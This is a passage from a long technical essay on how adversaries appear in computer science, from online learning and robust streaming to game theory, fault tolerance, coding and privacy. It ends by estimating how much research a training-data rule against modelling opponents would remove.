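An adversary can make some problems impossible to learn even though they are easy to learn from random examples. Suppose a learner sees numbers between 0 and 1 and must predict whether each one is above an unknown cut-off. The adversary presents 0.5 first and declares the prediction wrong. If that puts 0.5 above the cut-off, it presents 0.25 next, and otherwise 0.75. By continuing to halve the range, the adversary can make a deterministic learner wrong every time while some cut-off still fits all its answers.

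Randomizing doesn't solve the learner's problem, even if the adversary doesn't react to the learner. The adversary can choose each answer in advance by tossing a coin and halve the range accordingly. Every learner is then wrong half the time on average, or 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds, although using the right cut-off would have produced no mistakes.

Learning theorists describe the difference with the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of inputs the rules can label in every possible way. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off is both below the smaller of two numbers and above the larger. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning when the inputs come independently from one distribution. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner while some rule still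 fits all the answers, and for cut-offs it is infinite.

The attack needs extremely precise numbers, since after 50 rounds the remaining range is narrower than 10⁻¹⁵. If every number has only 30 binary digits, a learner who goes with the majority of the remaining cut-offs makes at most about 30 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of those cut-offs.

Neural networks also have infinite Littlestone dimension, as Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020) note in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, and people often read this as an impossibility result. Their follow-up, *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021), shows how little randomness removes it. The adversary no longer picks an input directly. It picks a probability distribution, which must not give any region more than 1/σ times its share under the uniform distribution. With σ =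 0.01, for example, it has to spread each number over a total length of at least 0.01. It can still base its choice on everything that has happened. The regret then grows roughly like

√(T d ln(T/(dσ))),

where d is the VC dimension, and the Littlestone dimension no longer matters.

Part of the reason is that Hedge, using a million evenly spaced cut-offs as experts, has regret of at most about 263 over 10,000 rounds compared with the best of them. The best possible cut-off may lie between two of these grid points, but that matters only for inputs that land in the same gap. When σ is 0.01, each input has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in any particular gap.

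An adaptive adversary might still aim at whichever gap already holds the most inputs. Haghtalab and colleagues show that this helps it little. With high probability, its inputs all appear in a list of independent, uniformly random numbers that is about 1/σ times as long, apart from logarithmic factors. Few numbers in such a list fall into any one gap, so few of the adversary's inputs do. The adversary's imprecision protects the learner whatever the adversary is trying to do, so ordinary measurement error could have the same effect.

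### Summaries that survive their own answers

Companies that handle large streams of data, such as internet traffic, often can't store everything, so they keep a small random summary called a sketch. A common task is to estimate the sum of the squared counts of the items, which is large when a few items dominate. If three items appear 3, 1 and 2 times, the sum is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. The AMS sketch, named after Alon, Matias and Szegedy, gives each item a random sign, adds up the signed counts and squares the result. Depending on the signs, the three items give 36, 16, 4 or 0, which average to 14. A practical sketch averages many such estimates.

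The average is correct only if the data don't depend on the signs. Suppose an adversary can see the estimates from a single counter. It adds one item, then a second. If the estimate rises to 4, the two signs match. If it falls to 0, they differ, and the adversary deletes the second item. After trying 1,000 items this way, it has kept about 500, all with the same sign. The true sum of squares is about 500, but the estimate is about 500² = 250,000.

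Random samples have a similar weakness. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026), Woodruff and Zhou describe an attack on a program that keeps each number it receives with some fixed probability. The adversary repeatedly halves a range, as it did with the cut-offs, moving to the upper half if the program kept the last number and to the lower half if it didn't. The sample ends up containing exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, so its median is useless as an estimate of the stream's median.

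Woodruff and Zhou stress that inputs can depend on an algorithm's earlier answers without anyone intending it. A network operator may reroute traffic because of a sketch's estimate, which changes the traffic the sketch processes next. A film site's recommendations affect what people watch, which affects later recommendations. A robust streaming algorithm must stay accurate however the next item depends on earlier answers, whether through a feedback loop or an attacker.

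If items arrive but never leave, robustness takes little memory. The sum of squares can only grow, and it doubles at most 40 times between one and a trillion. An algorithm that only has to be right within a factor of about two can therefore keep about 40 separate sketches. It repeats its last answer until the current sketch shows that the answer is out of date, then publishes a new one and switches to a fresh sketch. The adversary learns almost nothing about the random signs in a sketch before the algorithm discards it.

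Deletions break this method, because the sum can rise and fall any number of times. They also defeat linear sketches, which store only weighted sums of the counts and underlie nearly all standard algorithms for streams with deletions. Robust linear sketches provably need memory that grows as a power of n, the number of possible items, while a fixed stream needs only about a power of log n.

In February 2026, *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* got around this barrier with an algorithm that is not a linear sketch. The algorithm draws new random signs as it runs and keeps a guess about the data that arrived earlier. It answers from the guess and the new sketches, and uses an older sketch to check the result. Whenever the check finds an error, the algorithm uses it to improve the guess, so it benefits from the opponent's successes without modeling the opponent. If the allowed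 relative error is ε, the check can find an error only about (1/ε²) log n times, so the opponent learns very little about the older sketch.

In July, *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (2026), by Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, extended the approach to related statistics, including the number of distinct items. The first version needed memory proportional to 1/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. In November, *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026), by a larger team including Gribelyuk and Lin, reduced this to 1/ε², with a computer-checked proof. For an error of 1%, the factor falls from 100 million to 10,000. A stream fixed in advance also requires 1/ε², so an adversary gains no advantage in this problem by reacting to the answers, apart from logarithmic factors. For at least one other streaming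 problem, resisting an adaptive adversary takes exponentially more memory.

The same paper deals with scientists who reuse one dataset. An analyst who chooses each question after seeing earlier answers can end up describing quirks of the sample instead of the population. Suppose she asks 10,000 such questions, each about the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, and wants every answer to be within 0.01. Collecting new data for each question would take on the order of 100 million samples. Earlier methods, which add noise to the answers, needed about a million. The new method needs about 20,000, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds however she chooses the next question, so it protects an honest scientist from misleading herself as well as it protects the data's owner from someone trying to get a wrong answer.

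## Where do adversaries appear when there is no opponent?

People who study sorting, factory planning, aircraft control, noisy telephone lines or the reuse of datasets often have no opponent, but they still prove theorems about an adversary. An AI that had never read about ciphers or auctions would still find adversaries in much of the rest of computer science.

### Sorting the worst list

Suppose a program sorts three names by comparing two at a time. The names can arrive in six orders, but two comparisons can produce only four combinations of results, so a deterministic program needs three comparisons on some lists. A program that makes random choices may do better on average. To find the limit, a computer scientist has to show that every such program does badly on some list.

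Andrew Yao published a way to do this in 1977. Choose any probability distribution D over the inputs. Then for every randomized program R,

max over x of E[cost(R, x)] ≥ min over A of E[cost(A, x) with x drawn from D],

where A ranges over the deterministic programs. R's cost on its worst input is at least its average cost over D. R is also a random choice among deterministic programs, so its average can't be lower than the best of theirs.

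Let D make all six orders of the three names equally likely. After the first comparison, three orders remain. The second comparison can single out at most one of them, and the other two need a third comparison. The best possible average is therefore (2 + 3 + 3)/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67 comparisons, and no randomized program can average fewer on its worst list. One program achieves this average on every list. It shuffles the names, puts the first two in order and compares the third with the later of them. If the third name comes last, which happens a third of the time, the program is finished. Otherwise it makes one more comparison.

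If there are finitely many programs and inputs, the minimax theorem implies that some distribution D gives the exact limit. There are usually far too many programs to compute that D, so researchers replace the adversary with random inputs from a distribution they guess, and work out the average.

### Planning a bakery by playing a game

A linear program is the problem of finding the best plan within given limits, when gains and the use of resources are proportional to the quantities in the plan. It maximizes cᵀx over all x ≥ 0 with Ax ≤ b. Its dual is the linear program that minimizes bᵀy over all y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy ≥ c. If both have solutions within their limits, their best values are equal. Von Stengel (2022) recounts in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* that George Dantzig explained his early ideas about linear programming to John von Neumann in October 1947. Von Neumann replied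 with a lecture on duality, which he suspected was equivalent to his minimax theorem.

A zero-sum game is easy to turn into a linear program. The player who wants a low payoff chooses a probability for each move and a number v. The program minimizes v, subject to the constraint that no opposing move earns more than v on average.

In 1951 Dantzig published a method for turning a linear program into a two-player game. Suppose a baker earns $3 per loaf and has flour for two loaves. The best plan is to bake two. The dual problem is to find the value of the flour, which is $3 for each loaf's worth. Dantzig's method turns the baker's problem into rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, in which rock beats scissors for $1, scissors beats paper for $3 and paper beats rock for $2.

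In equilibrium, both players choose rock half the time, scissors a third of the time and paper a sixth of the time. Against this mixture, a player who always shows rock wins 1 × 1/3 from scissors and loses 2 × 1/6 to paper, so she breaks even. The other two moves also break even. Dividing the probability of scissors by that of paper gives 2, the number of loaves. Dividing the probability of rock by that of paper gives 3, the value of the flour.

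The method fails if the equilibrium never uses the move that corresponds to paper, because it then divides by zero. Dantzig acknowledged this gap. According to von Stengel, the assumption usually used to fill it is enough to prove duality by itself, which makes the game unnecessary. In 2013 Ilan Adler showed how any method for solving zero-sum games can either solve a linear program or prove that it has no best solution. Brooks and Reny, in *A canonical game*, found a single game that does both directly, and von Stengel did the same by adding a row to Dantzig's game. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023) extends the correspondence to a broader class of optimization problems.

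Advances in one subject therefore carry over to the other. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier algorithms for linear programming were only weakly polynomial, so the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, for which the bound on operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Since zero-sum games are linear programs, the algorithm solves them too, and the bound does not depend on how many digits the payoffs have.

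The simplex method, an older way to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted plans. On specially built problems, it can take a very long path. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) compares this to getting the worst possible directions at every corner. With six choices, someone who rolls a die instead avoids the worst one five times out of six. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that slight random changes to the data make the simplex method run in polynomial time. As in online learning, ordinary measurement error may be enough to avoid the worst case.

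OpenAI's November release also refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Kalai had tried to settle in an online collaboration in 2010 (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). In some high-dimensional shapes, even the shortest walk between two corners exceeds any polynomial bound. A simplex method that only steps between corners can't be fast on such shapes, even if it always takes the best next step. Huiberts sees little practical relevance in the result, because the smallest such shape apparently has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions and working programs slightly change the constraints as they run.

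### Boosting

Boosting, which combines weak predictors into a strong one, is also a zero-sum game. Suppose a company has a set of labelled emails and many crude rules for spotting spam. One player picks an email, the other picks a rule, and the second player wins if the rule classifies the email correctly.

Suppose that however we distribute weight over the emails, some rule is right on at least 1/2 + γ of the weight. By the minimax theorem, we can then weight the rules so that, for every email, at least 1/2 + γ of the weight is on rules that classify it correctly. A majority vote with these weights therefore classifies every email correctly. For example, if three rules are each wrong about a different one of three emails, their majority is right about all three.

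The Hedge algorithm can find such a mixture if it weights emails instead of forecasters. In each round, the learner picks a rule that does well under the current weights, and Hedge then lowers the weight of the emails that the rule got right. Hedge's regret bound implies that a vote of the chosen rules is correct on all N emails after more than (ln N)/(2γ²) rounds. With 10,000 emails and γ = 0.1, 461 rounds are enough.

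The learner's opponent here is a formula for multiplying weights, but it can still cause harm. If someone has mislabeled an email, sensible rules keep disagreeing with the label, and the email's share of the weight keeps growing. Later rules may then fit the mistake and become less accurate on new emails.

### Games that measure memory

In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer described an imaginary computer with two kinds of choice. At some steps it answers yes if at least one option leads to yes, and at others only if every option does. This is called alternation, and it amounts to a game between a claimant, who chooses at the first kind of step, and a challenger, who chooses at the second. Games that last a polynomial number of moves can express exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and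 no time limit.

An ordinary computer can find the winner of a game by trying each option in turn and reusing its memory. If the game has 100 moves with two options each, the computer may have to examine 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, but it only has to remember the current one.

The other half of the proof turns a long computation into a short game. Suppose a program has 100 bits of memory. It has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so if it ever stops, it stops within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The claimant says the program ends with the answer yes, and names the state it will be in halfway through. The challenger picks either half, and the claimant has to name the state halfway through that half. After 100 rounds only one step is left, which anyone can check. If the original claim was false, at least one half is false in every round, so the challenger can win by always picking a false half.

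The claimant and the challenger, like the logicians' ∃ and ∀, need no motives. But a challenger who wants to win must know which half is false, and working that out may be as hard as answering the original question.

### Proofs from an untrusted prover

Random questions can replace the challenger's knowledge. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time and a source of random numbers exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power. If a statement is true, some prover can convince the verifier, but if it is false, every prover has only a small probability of doing so.

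The sum-check protocol is the main example. A prover claims that a polynomial p in 100 variables sums to S over all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The polynomial has degree at most 3 in each variable, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime q.

1. The prover sends a polynomial g in one variable, which is supposed to be the sum with the first variable left open. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = S.
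2. The verifier picks a random number r and substitutes it for the first variable. The prover now has to show that the sum over the other 99 variables is g(r).
3. They repeat this for each variable. At the end no sum is left, and the verifier computes the value of p directly.

If the claimed sum S is wrong, the true g would fail the check, so the prover has to send a false one. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so the false g matches the true one at the random point r with probability at most 3/q. Otherwise the prover must defend another false sum. Over 100 rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 300/q, which is less than 2 in 10¹⁶ if q is close to 2⁶¹.

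Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. A weak computer can therefore check a much stronger one's claim about who wins a game of polynomial length. The check is reliable whatever the prover does, so it requires no assumption about why a prover might lie.

The theorem depends on how computers work inside, since the verifier has to turn the computation into a polynomial. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a new result that shows this dependence. Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed a black box, a device that computers can consult but not inspect. With access to it, quantum computers can efficiently solve some problem that has no interactive proof, whereas without black boxes, every problem they can solve efficiently has an interactive proof. Together with another recent paper, the result also gives the first black box that separates proofs with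 one prover from proofs with several, which settles a question from Fortnow's doctoral thesis.

### Writing a program by winning a game

Program synthesis constructs a program automatically from a description of what it should do. When the program has to keep responding to events, researchers treat everything outside it as the other player in a game. Suppose a controller runs the pump for a household water tank. Each minute it may add two litres, and the household then takes zero, one or two. The tank must never overflow, and the household must always get the amount it wants.

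A synthesis tool can work backwards from failure. It first marks every water level at which the controller could fail within a minute, whatever the controller does. It then marks every level from which the household can force the tank to a marked level, and repeats this step until there are no new levels to mark.

If the tank holds two litres, the tool marks the one-litre level first, because pumping makes the tank overflow and not pumping fails if the household wants two litres. It then marks the empty and full levels, because the household can bring the tank to one litre from either. The controller must pump when the tank is empty and can't pump when it is full, so in both cases the tank holds two litres and the household can take one. Every level is now marked, which proves that no controller can do the job. With a three-litre tank the tool marks nothing, and a controller that pumps whenever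 one litre or less remains always succeeds.

Requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer" lead to parity games. The players move forever around a finite set of numbered positions, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. The *OpenAI Math Collection* from October 2026 includes algorithms for parity games and related games with chance moves, with running times that grow a little faster than a polynomial. In November Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games with chance moves in which both players see everything. It should also solve parity games, because *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, by Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, shows how to translate parity games efficiently into games of that kind. The game built from a written requirement can still be enormous.

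The household in this example isn't trying to empty the tank, and the controller works regardless of what the household wants. Designing for every possible behavior can be too cautious when the environment consists of other programs with their own tasks. Researchers in rational synthesis instead assume that those programs pursue known goals. By the three-way test, the guarantee then depends on those goals rather than on a quantifier over all behaviors.

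### Faults that look like treachery

In the 1970s researchers at SRI International worked for NASA on a flight-control system in which several computers did the same calculations and voted on the results. Voting can fail if a broken component gives different readings to different computers. For example, it may send a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which one computer reads as 0 and another reads as 1. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport published an analysis of the problem in 1980. Two years later they presented the problem as a story about Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors. Engineers now call a fault Byzantine if the faulty part may do anything.

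Suppose computer A sends a reading of 0 or 1 to computers B and C, which then tell each other what they received. At most one of the three is faulty. The working computers among B and C must settle on the same value, and if A works, that value must be A's reading. Three cases show that this is impossible:

- A works and sends 1 to both, but C is faulty and tells B that it received 0. B has to settle on 1.
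- A works and sends 0 to both, but B is faulty and tells C that it received 1. C has to settle on 0.
- A is faulty and sends 1 to B and 0 to C, which report this correctly. B has the same information as when C was faulty, so it settles on 1. C has the same information as when B was faulty, so it settles on 0, and they disagree.

More messages don't help, because a faulty computer can keep sending whatever a working one would have sent if it had received the other reading.

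In general, n computers can tolerate f Byzantine faults only if n > 3f. If 3f computers were enough, three computers could each simulate a third of them and solve the problem that the three cases show is impossible. Four computers are enough for one fault. B, C and D tell each other what A sent, and each takes the majority of its three values. If A works, the faulty computer can corrupt only one of the three values. If A is faulty, B, C and D all work, so they see the same values and reach the same majority.

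If A can sign its readings, C cannot claim to have received a 0 that A never sent, and three computers can tolerate one fault. A broken circuit is very unlikely to forge even a simple signature by accident, but an intelligent attacker may manage it, so a system that faces attackers needs real cryptography. Without signatures, the bound n > 3f is the same for broken circuits and traitors.

### Random noise and worst-case errors

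At Bell Labs in the late 1940s, Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming both studied how to send messages over unreliable lines. In Shannon's basic model, the line flips each bit independently with some probability. Hamming wanted codes that correct every pattern of errors up to a certain number.

Hamming's best-known code sends four bits of data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and uses positions 1, 2 and 4 for checks. The sender sets bit 1 so that positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 contain an even number of 1s. Bit 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and bit 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If any single bit flips on the way, the receiver can find it by adding the numbers of the checks that fail. For example, if bit 5 flips, checks 1 and 4 fail, and the receiver corrects bit 1 + 4 = 5.

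The two models can give very different answers. Suppose a sender transmits a million bits and about 30% of them flip. If chance flips each bit with probability p, Shannon's theorem allows up to

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of message per transmitted bit, with a negligible risk of error. For p = 0.3 this is about 0.119, so the sender can convey almost 119,000 bits.

If an adversary chooses which 300,000 of a million bits to flip, no code can reliably distinguish more than four messages, or two bits of information. The transmissions for any five messages form ten pairs. At each position, the five bits split at best three against two, so at most six of the ten pairs differ there. Some pair therefore differs in at most 600,000 positions. The adversary can flip half of the bits where that pair differs, producing a string that could have come from either message.

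The adversary must know the code to do this damage. If the sender and receiver secretly agree on a random order for the bits and a random mask to hide their values, the flips land at random positions in the codeword. The sender can then convey nearly as much as in Shannon's model. The searcher who opened boxes from a random starting point protected herself in a similar way.

A real channel usually lies between independent noise and the worst case. A scratch on a disc, for example, damages neighbouring bits, which independent noise would rarely do, but its position doesn't depend on the code. Engineers who know the physics can design for scratches, and they need to assume the worst case only to the extent that they don't know what causes the errors.

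### When the rest of the program is the adversary

The maximum-flow problem is to find the most water, traffic or data that can pass through a network without exceeding the capacity of any link. After about seventy years of research, *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) gave an algorithm that takes m^(1+o(1)) time for a network with m links, which is almost proportional to the time needed to read the network.

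The algorithm starts with some flow and improves it over and over by sending more around a cycle of links. In each round it looks for a cycle Δ that makes

gᵀΔ / ‖LΔ‖₁

as low as possible. The numerator is the change in a score that combines the flow's cost with how close it comes to the capacity limits. The denominator adds up the lengths of the links in the cycle, which are large for links near their limits.

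The algorithm runs for about m^(1+o(1)) rounds, so reading the whole network in each one would take too long. Instead, it keeps a data structure based on random trees. A tree connects all the points of the network without forming a cycle, so adding any other link creates exactly one cycle. If the algorithm draws the tree in a suitable way, one of these cycles is nearly as good as the best cycle with probability at least 1/2. Drawing a few trees makes failure unlikely.

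This argument assumes that g and L don't depend on the trees. But the trees determine which cycle the algorithm uses, and sending flow around that cycle changes both g and L. The rest of the algorithm only uses the data structure to find the next cycle, but in doing so it acts as an adaptive adversary, much like the one that learned the sketch's signs from its estimates.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by using what they know about this adversary. Let f be the current flow and f* an optimal one. Nobody knows f* yet, but f* − f is always a good enough answer to the next request, and it changes only as f does. The data structure can therefore update its trees around the links whose flow has changed a lot.

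The data structure can still fail, so Chen and colleagues describe its maintenance as a "rebuilding game". The structure has several levels, and the deeper ones take less time to rebuild. In each round the adversary chooses a hidden number, and the search for a cycle can fail only if some level was last rebuilt when the number was more than twice as large. The player doesn't know which level is causing the failures, so she starts with the one that is fastest to rebuild, rebuilds it a limited number of times and moves up a level if failures continue. Each time she rebuilds a level that is causing failures, the number associated with it falls by at least half. Since the number has to stay within known limits, this can't happen often, and the total running time stays almost linear.

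This example is harder to classify than the others. The proof relies on what the rest of the algorithm is moving toward. That part is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it searches for a flow that scores well. A strict rule against representing another system's goal might apply here, even though that system is only a few formulas long.

Later work removed the need for this knowledge. *A Deterministic Almost-Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum-Cost Flow* (van den Brand, Chen and colleagues, 2023) eliminated the randomness by working with one set of trees at a time and switching to the next when it fails, but the proof still depended on f* − f. According to *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues, 2026), a data structure from 2024 was the first to find the cycles efficiently for every sequence of updates, whatever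 produces it. Researchers could then use it for networks that gain links one at a time, which the 2022 version was not built to handle. The 2024 data structure was extremely complicated, and Kyng and colleagues have since replaced it with a simpler and faster one.

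## How much research and practical use would the exclusion remove?

A rule against modelling opponents could remove very different amounts of computer science, depending on its scope. A narrow cut would remove only work that models human attackers or participants, including data on how people bid or why they fall for phishing emails. A field cut would remove every field that needs an opponent to define its subject: cryptography, security, algorithmic game theory, mechanism design and the adversarial part of online learning. A total cut would also remove every argument that uses an adversary, in any field.

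The total cut needs a limit because logicians can treat any quantifier as a player in a game, so a literal ban would remove most of mathematics. In the table, the total cut covers worst-case performance guarantees and proofs in which an imagined opponent picks inputs or replies to moves. Plain statements about results, such as "this program returns a sorted list for every input", remain.

| Area | Narrow cut removes | Field cut also removes | Total cut also removes | Stays under all three |
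|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Auctions fitted to how people bid | Algorithms for auctions and equilibria | Worst-case running times, competitive ratios | The algorithms themselves, average running times |
| Complexity | Nothing | Cryptographic hardness, the hardness of equilibria | NP-completeness, PSPACE games, interactive proofs | Average-case hardness, proofs that some problems have no algorithm |
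| Programming languages | Almost nothing | Type systems that stop secrets from leaking | Proofs that a module works inside any surrounding program | Compilers, parsers, ordinary type checking |
| Systems | Attacker profiles, defences against phishing | Encryption, passwords, access control | Byzantine fault tolerance, worst-case paging bounds | File systems, recovery from random faults |
| Databases | Fraud detection based on fraudsters' habits | Encrypted storage, differential privacy | Sketches that survive adaptive inputs | Indexes, query planning, crash recovery |
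| Machine learning | Models of human play, as in Cicero | Poker programs, regret bounds, resistance to tampered data | Boosting as a game, guarantees for every data source | Training on examples and testing on new ones |
| Verification | Nothing | Proofs about protocols and confidentiality | Controllers found by solving a game | Proofs of correctness and memory safety |

### Counting papers

Paper counts give a rough measure of how much research the exclusion would remove. arXiv has a category for cryptography and security, separate from its game theory category, which includes mechanism design. *Article statistics for 2025* reports that arXiv received 136,823 computer science articles that year, plus 15,395 cross-lists, which are papers that belong mainly to another subject. The *Cryptography and Security* list for 2025 has 7,924 entries, or 5.2% of the combined total. *Cryptography and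 Security* (2026) has 657 entries for January 2026, close to the 2025 monthly average of 660.

Three months of listings give an estimate of game theory's share for the year. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2025) has 140 entries for October, and the corresponding lists have 111 for March and 115 for August. Together, these are 0.9% of all computer science entries in those months. The two categories combined therefore make up about 6%, with some papers counted twice.

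Cross-listing inflates this figure. Of the 87 entries in *Cryptography and Security* (2025) for 16 and 17 June, 23 have a different main category. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) divide each paper equally among its computer science categories. By that method, the average entry from those two days counts as about 0.64 of a security paper. If the rest of the year was similar, the share of cryptography and security falls from 5.2% to about 3.3%. The lower figure better reflects how much research effort goes into security, but a developer who deletes every paper with a security label will still delete 5.2%.

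The labels also miss some adversarial work. Eight of the 23 cross-listed papers came from machine learning, including one about attackers who reconstruct private data by sending malicious updates. They were counted only because their authors added a second label. Much work in online learning assumes that an adversary chooses the data, but has no reason to carry a security label. Cryptographers also have their own preprint archive, and IACR's *All papers in 2025* lists 2,337 papers. Even if none of them were also on arXiv, adding them to both the numerator and the denominator would raise the combined share only to about 7.5%.

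Other papers have the label but probably model no attacker. The first 50 security titles for 2025 include one on project planning and one on blockchains in Islamic finance. About a dozen of the first 50 game theory titles for October concern fair division, where the problem is often how to share out items so that nobody would rather have someone else's share. To solve it, a mathematician needs to know how much each person values the items, but not how anyone will behave.

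CSRankings' *Computer Science Rankings*, which compares universities by their publications at selective conferences, gives a larger number. It divides computer science into 27 areas, and the field cut would remove three of them (computer security, cryptography, and economics and computation), or 11%. This is a share of subjects, not papers, so machine learning counts the same as cryptography. The three subjects are also established, since an area qualifies only if at least 50 leading US research universities have published in its top conferences within ten years, according to CSRankings' *FAQ*.

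No such count exists for all the research the exclusion would remove, because both systems classify papers by subject, not by method of proof. They would classify a database paper the same way whether or not its appendix contained a worst-case bound.

### What other fields borrow from cryptography

Many of the remaining fields use tools that cryptographers designed, so the exclusion would affect more than the 6% share it removes.

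Programs often store names in a hash table, which uses a formula to assign each name to a numbered slot. Looking up a name is fast if the names are spread evenly. If 100,000 names all land in one slot, and the program compares each new name with those already there, it makes about five billion comparisons to store them. In 2011 researchers showed that attackers could stall web servers by sending form fields whose names were chosen to land in the same slot.

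Larry Carter and Mark Wegman had published a partial remedy, universal hashing, in 1979. The program picks its formula at random from a family in which any two given names share a slot with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of slots. For any 100,000 names in as many slots, a lookup then meets at most one other name on average. This works against an oblivious adversary, but an attacker who can time the server's replies may discover which names collide and send more of them. Several programming languages therefore switched to SipHash, a fast keyed function designed to be pseudorandom, like the F_k in the encryption scheme. An AI trained under the field cut could derive universal hashing but would have no reason to prefer SipHash.

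Complexity theorists borrow the idea of a pseudorandom generator, which a research abstract in IACR's news (2025) calls a foundational primitive of cryptography. Suppose an efficient algorithm uses a million random bits and gives the right answer two thirds of the time. If a generator can stretch a 20-bit seed into a million bits that the algorithm cannot distinguish from random ones, a computer can run the algorithm on all 2²⁰ seeds, about a million, and take the majority answer, which no longer depends on chance. The algorithm itself is the attacker here, because if it did noticeably worse on the generator's output than on random bits, that difference would distinguish the two. Generators for this purpose can be slower than those for encryption, and their existence follows from different assumptions, but their definition comes from the same idea.

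Software updates depend on cryptography more directly. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file, can reveal that a download was damaged. It doesn't protect against someone who replaces the file, because that person can calculate a new checksum too. A digital signature does, since only the software's maker has the key that produces it. But if a device accepts every correctly signed update, an attacker can send it an old version that has a known flaw and a genuine signature. A programmer can call a signature library without knowing how signatures work, but has to think about hostile senders to realize that the device should also refuse older versions.

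### Differential privacy

Suppose a clinic publishes the number of its patients who have gum disease. The figure is 412 in May and 413 in June, and Carl is the only new patient. Anyone who knows this can infer from two harmless-looking totals that he has gum disease.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits what such totals can reveal. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible outputs,

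Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The clinic can achieve this by adding random noise to the count. If the true count is c, the clinic publishes a number y with probability density (ε/2)·exp(−ε|y − c|). Changing Carl's record moves c by at most 1, so |y − c| changes by at most 1, and the density changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

With ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average. Suppose an observer knows everyone's diagnosis except Carl's and gives even odds that he has the disease. After seeing the noisy count, the observer can be at most 52.5% sure of his diagnosis. Each count can shift the odds by the same factor, so if the clinic publishes twelve such counts over a year, the observer could become up to 77% sure.

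This definition covers every observer, whatever they already know or want, so by the three-way test it contains only a quantifier. Someone still has to choose ε, which depends on how much harm a disclosure would do and how much accuracy the clinic needs. The field cut would remove differential privacy because researchers developed it to protect people from snoops, but the same kind of noise helps scientists who analyze the same dataset repeatedly. Two of the papers in arXiv's June security listings are about differentially private machine learning and have machine learning as their main category, so a filter based on labels could remove them from both fields.

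### Can average cases replace worst cases?

If the total cut removed worst-case guarantees, computer scientists could still study how algorithms perform on random inputs. This average-case analysis often gives more realistic numbers. Quicksort, a sorting method, picks one item, splits the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and sorts both parts in the same way. If it always picks the first item, it makes about 156,000 comparisons on average to sort 10,000 names in random order, but almost 50 million in the worst case.

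The worst case, however, is a list that is already in order. People often sort a list and then add a few names, so a program can easily receive a nearly sorted list that no adversary chose. The average for random lists doesn't apply to such lists. If quicksort picks its item at random instead, the average of 156,000 holds for every list of distinct names. This guarantee holds against an oblivious adversary, so the total cut would remove it.

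The simplex method for linear programming provides the best-known case for looking beyond the worst case. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of problems on which it is extremely slow. One version with three variables is to maximize 100x + 10y + z, where none of the variables is negative and

- x ≤ 1
- 20x + y ≤ 100
- 200x + 20y + z ≤ 10,000.

The permitted points form a distorted cube. Dantzig's original rule always increases the variable that adds most to the total per unit, so it starts with x, which adds 100 per unit but can't go above 1. It visits all eight corners, and the total rises through 0, 100, 900, 1,000, 9,000, 9,100, 9,900 and 10,000. Raising z first would have reached the best corner in one step. With 50 variables, the same pattern takes 2⁵⁰ − 1 steps, or about 10¹⁵.

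In practice the simplex method rarely takes many steps. A purely geometric explanation might have come from Warren Hirsch's conjecture that f − d steps are always enough to get between any two corners of a polyhedron with f faces in d dimensions. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) recounts that Francisco Santos disproved this in 2012, though the paths in his counterexample were still short enough to satisfy a weaker, polynomial bound. The November 2026 refutation of the polynomial version of the conjecture also rules out an explanation based on that weaker bound.

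*Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2022) cites average-case work by Karl-Heinz Borgwardt, who proved in 1982 that, for a certain kind of random linear program, a version of the simplex method needs only a polynomial number of steps on average. But a real factory's constraints have a structure that random ones lack. For example, most machines play no part in making most products, so most of the numbers in its constraints are zero.

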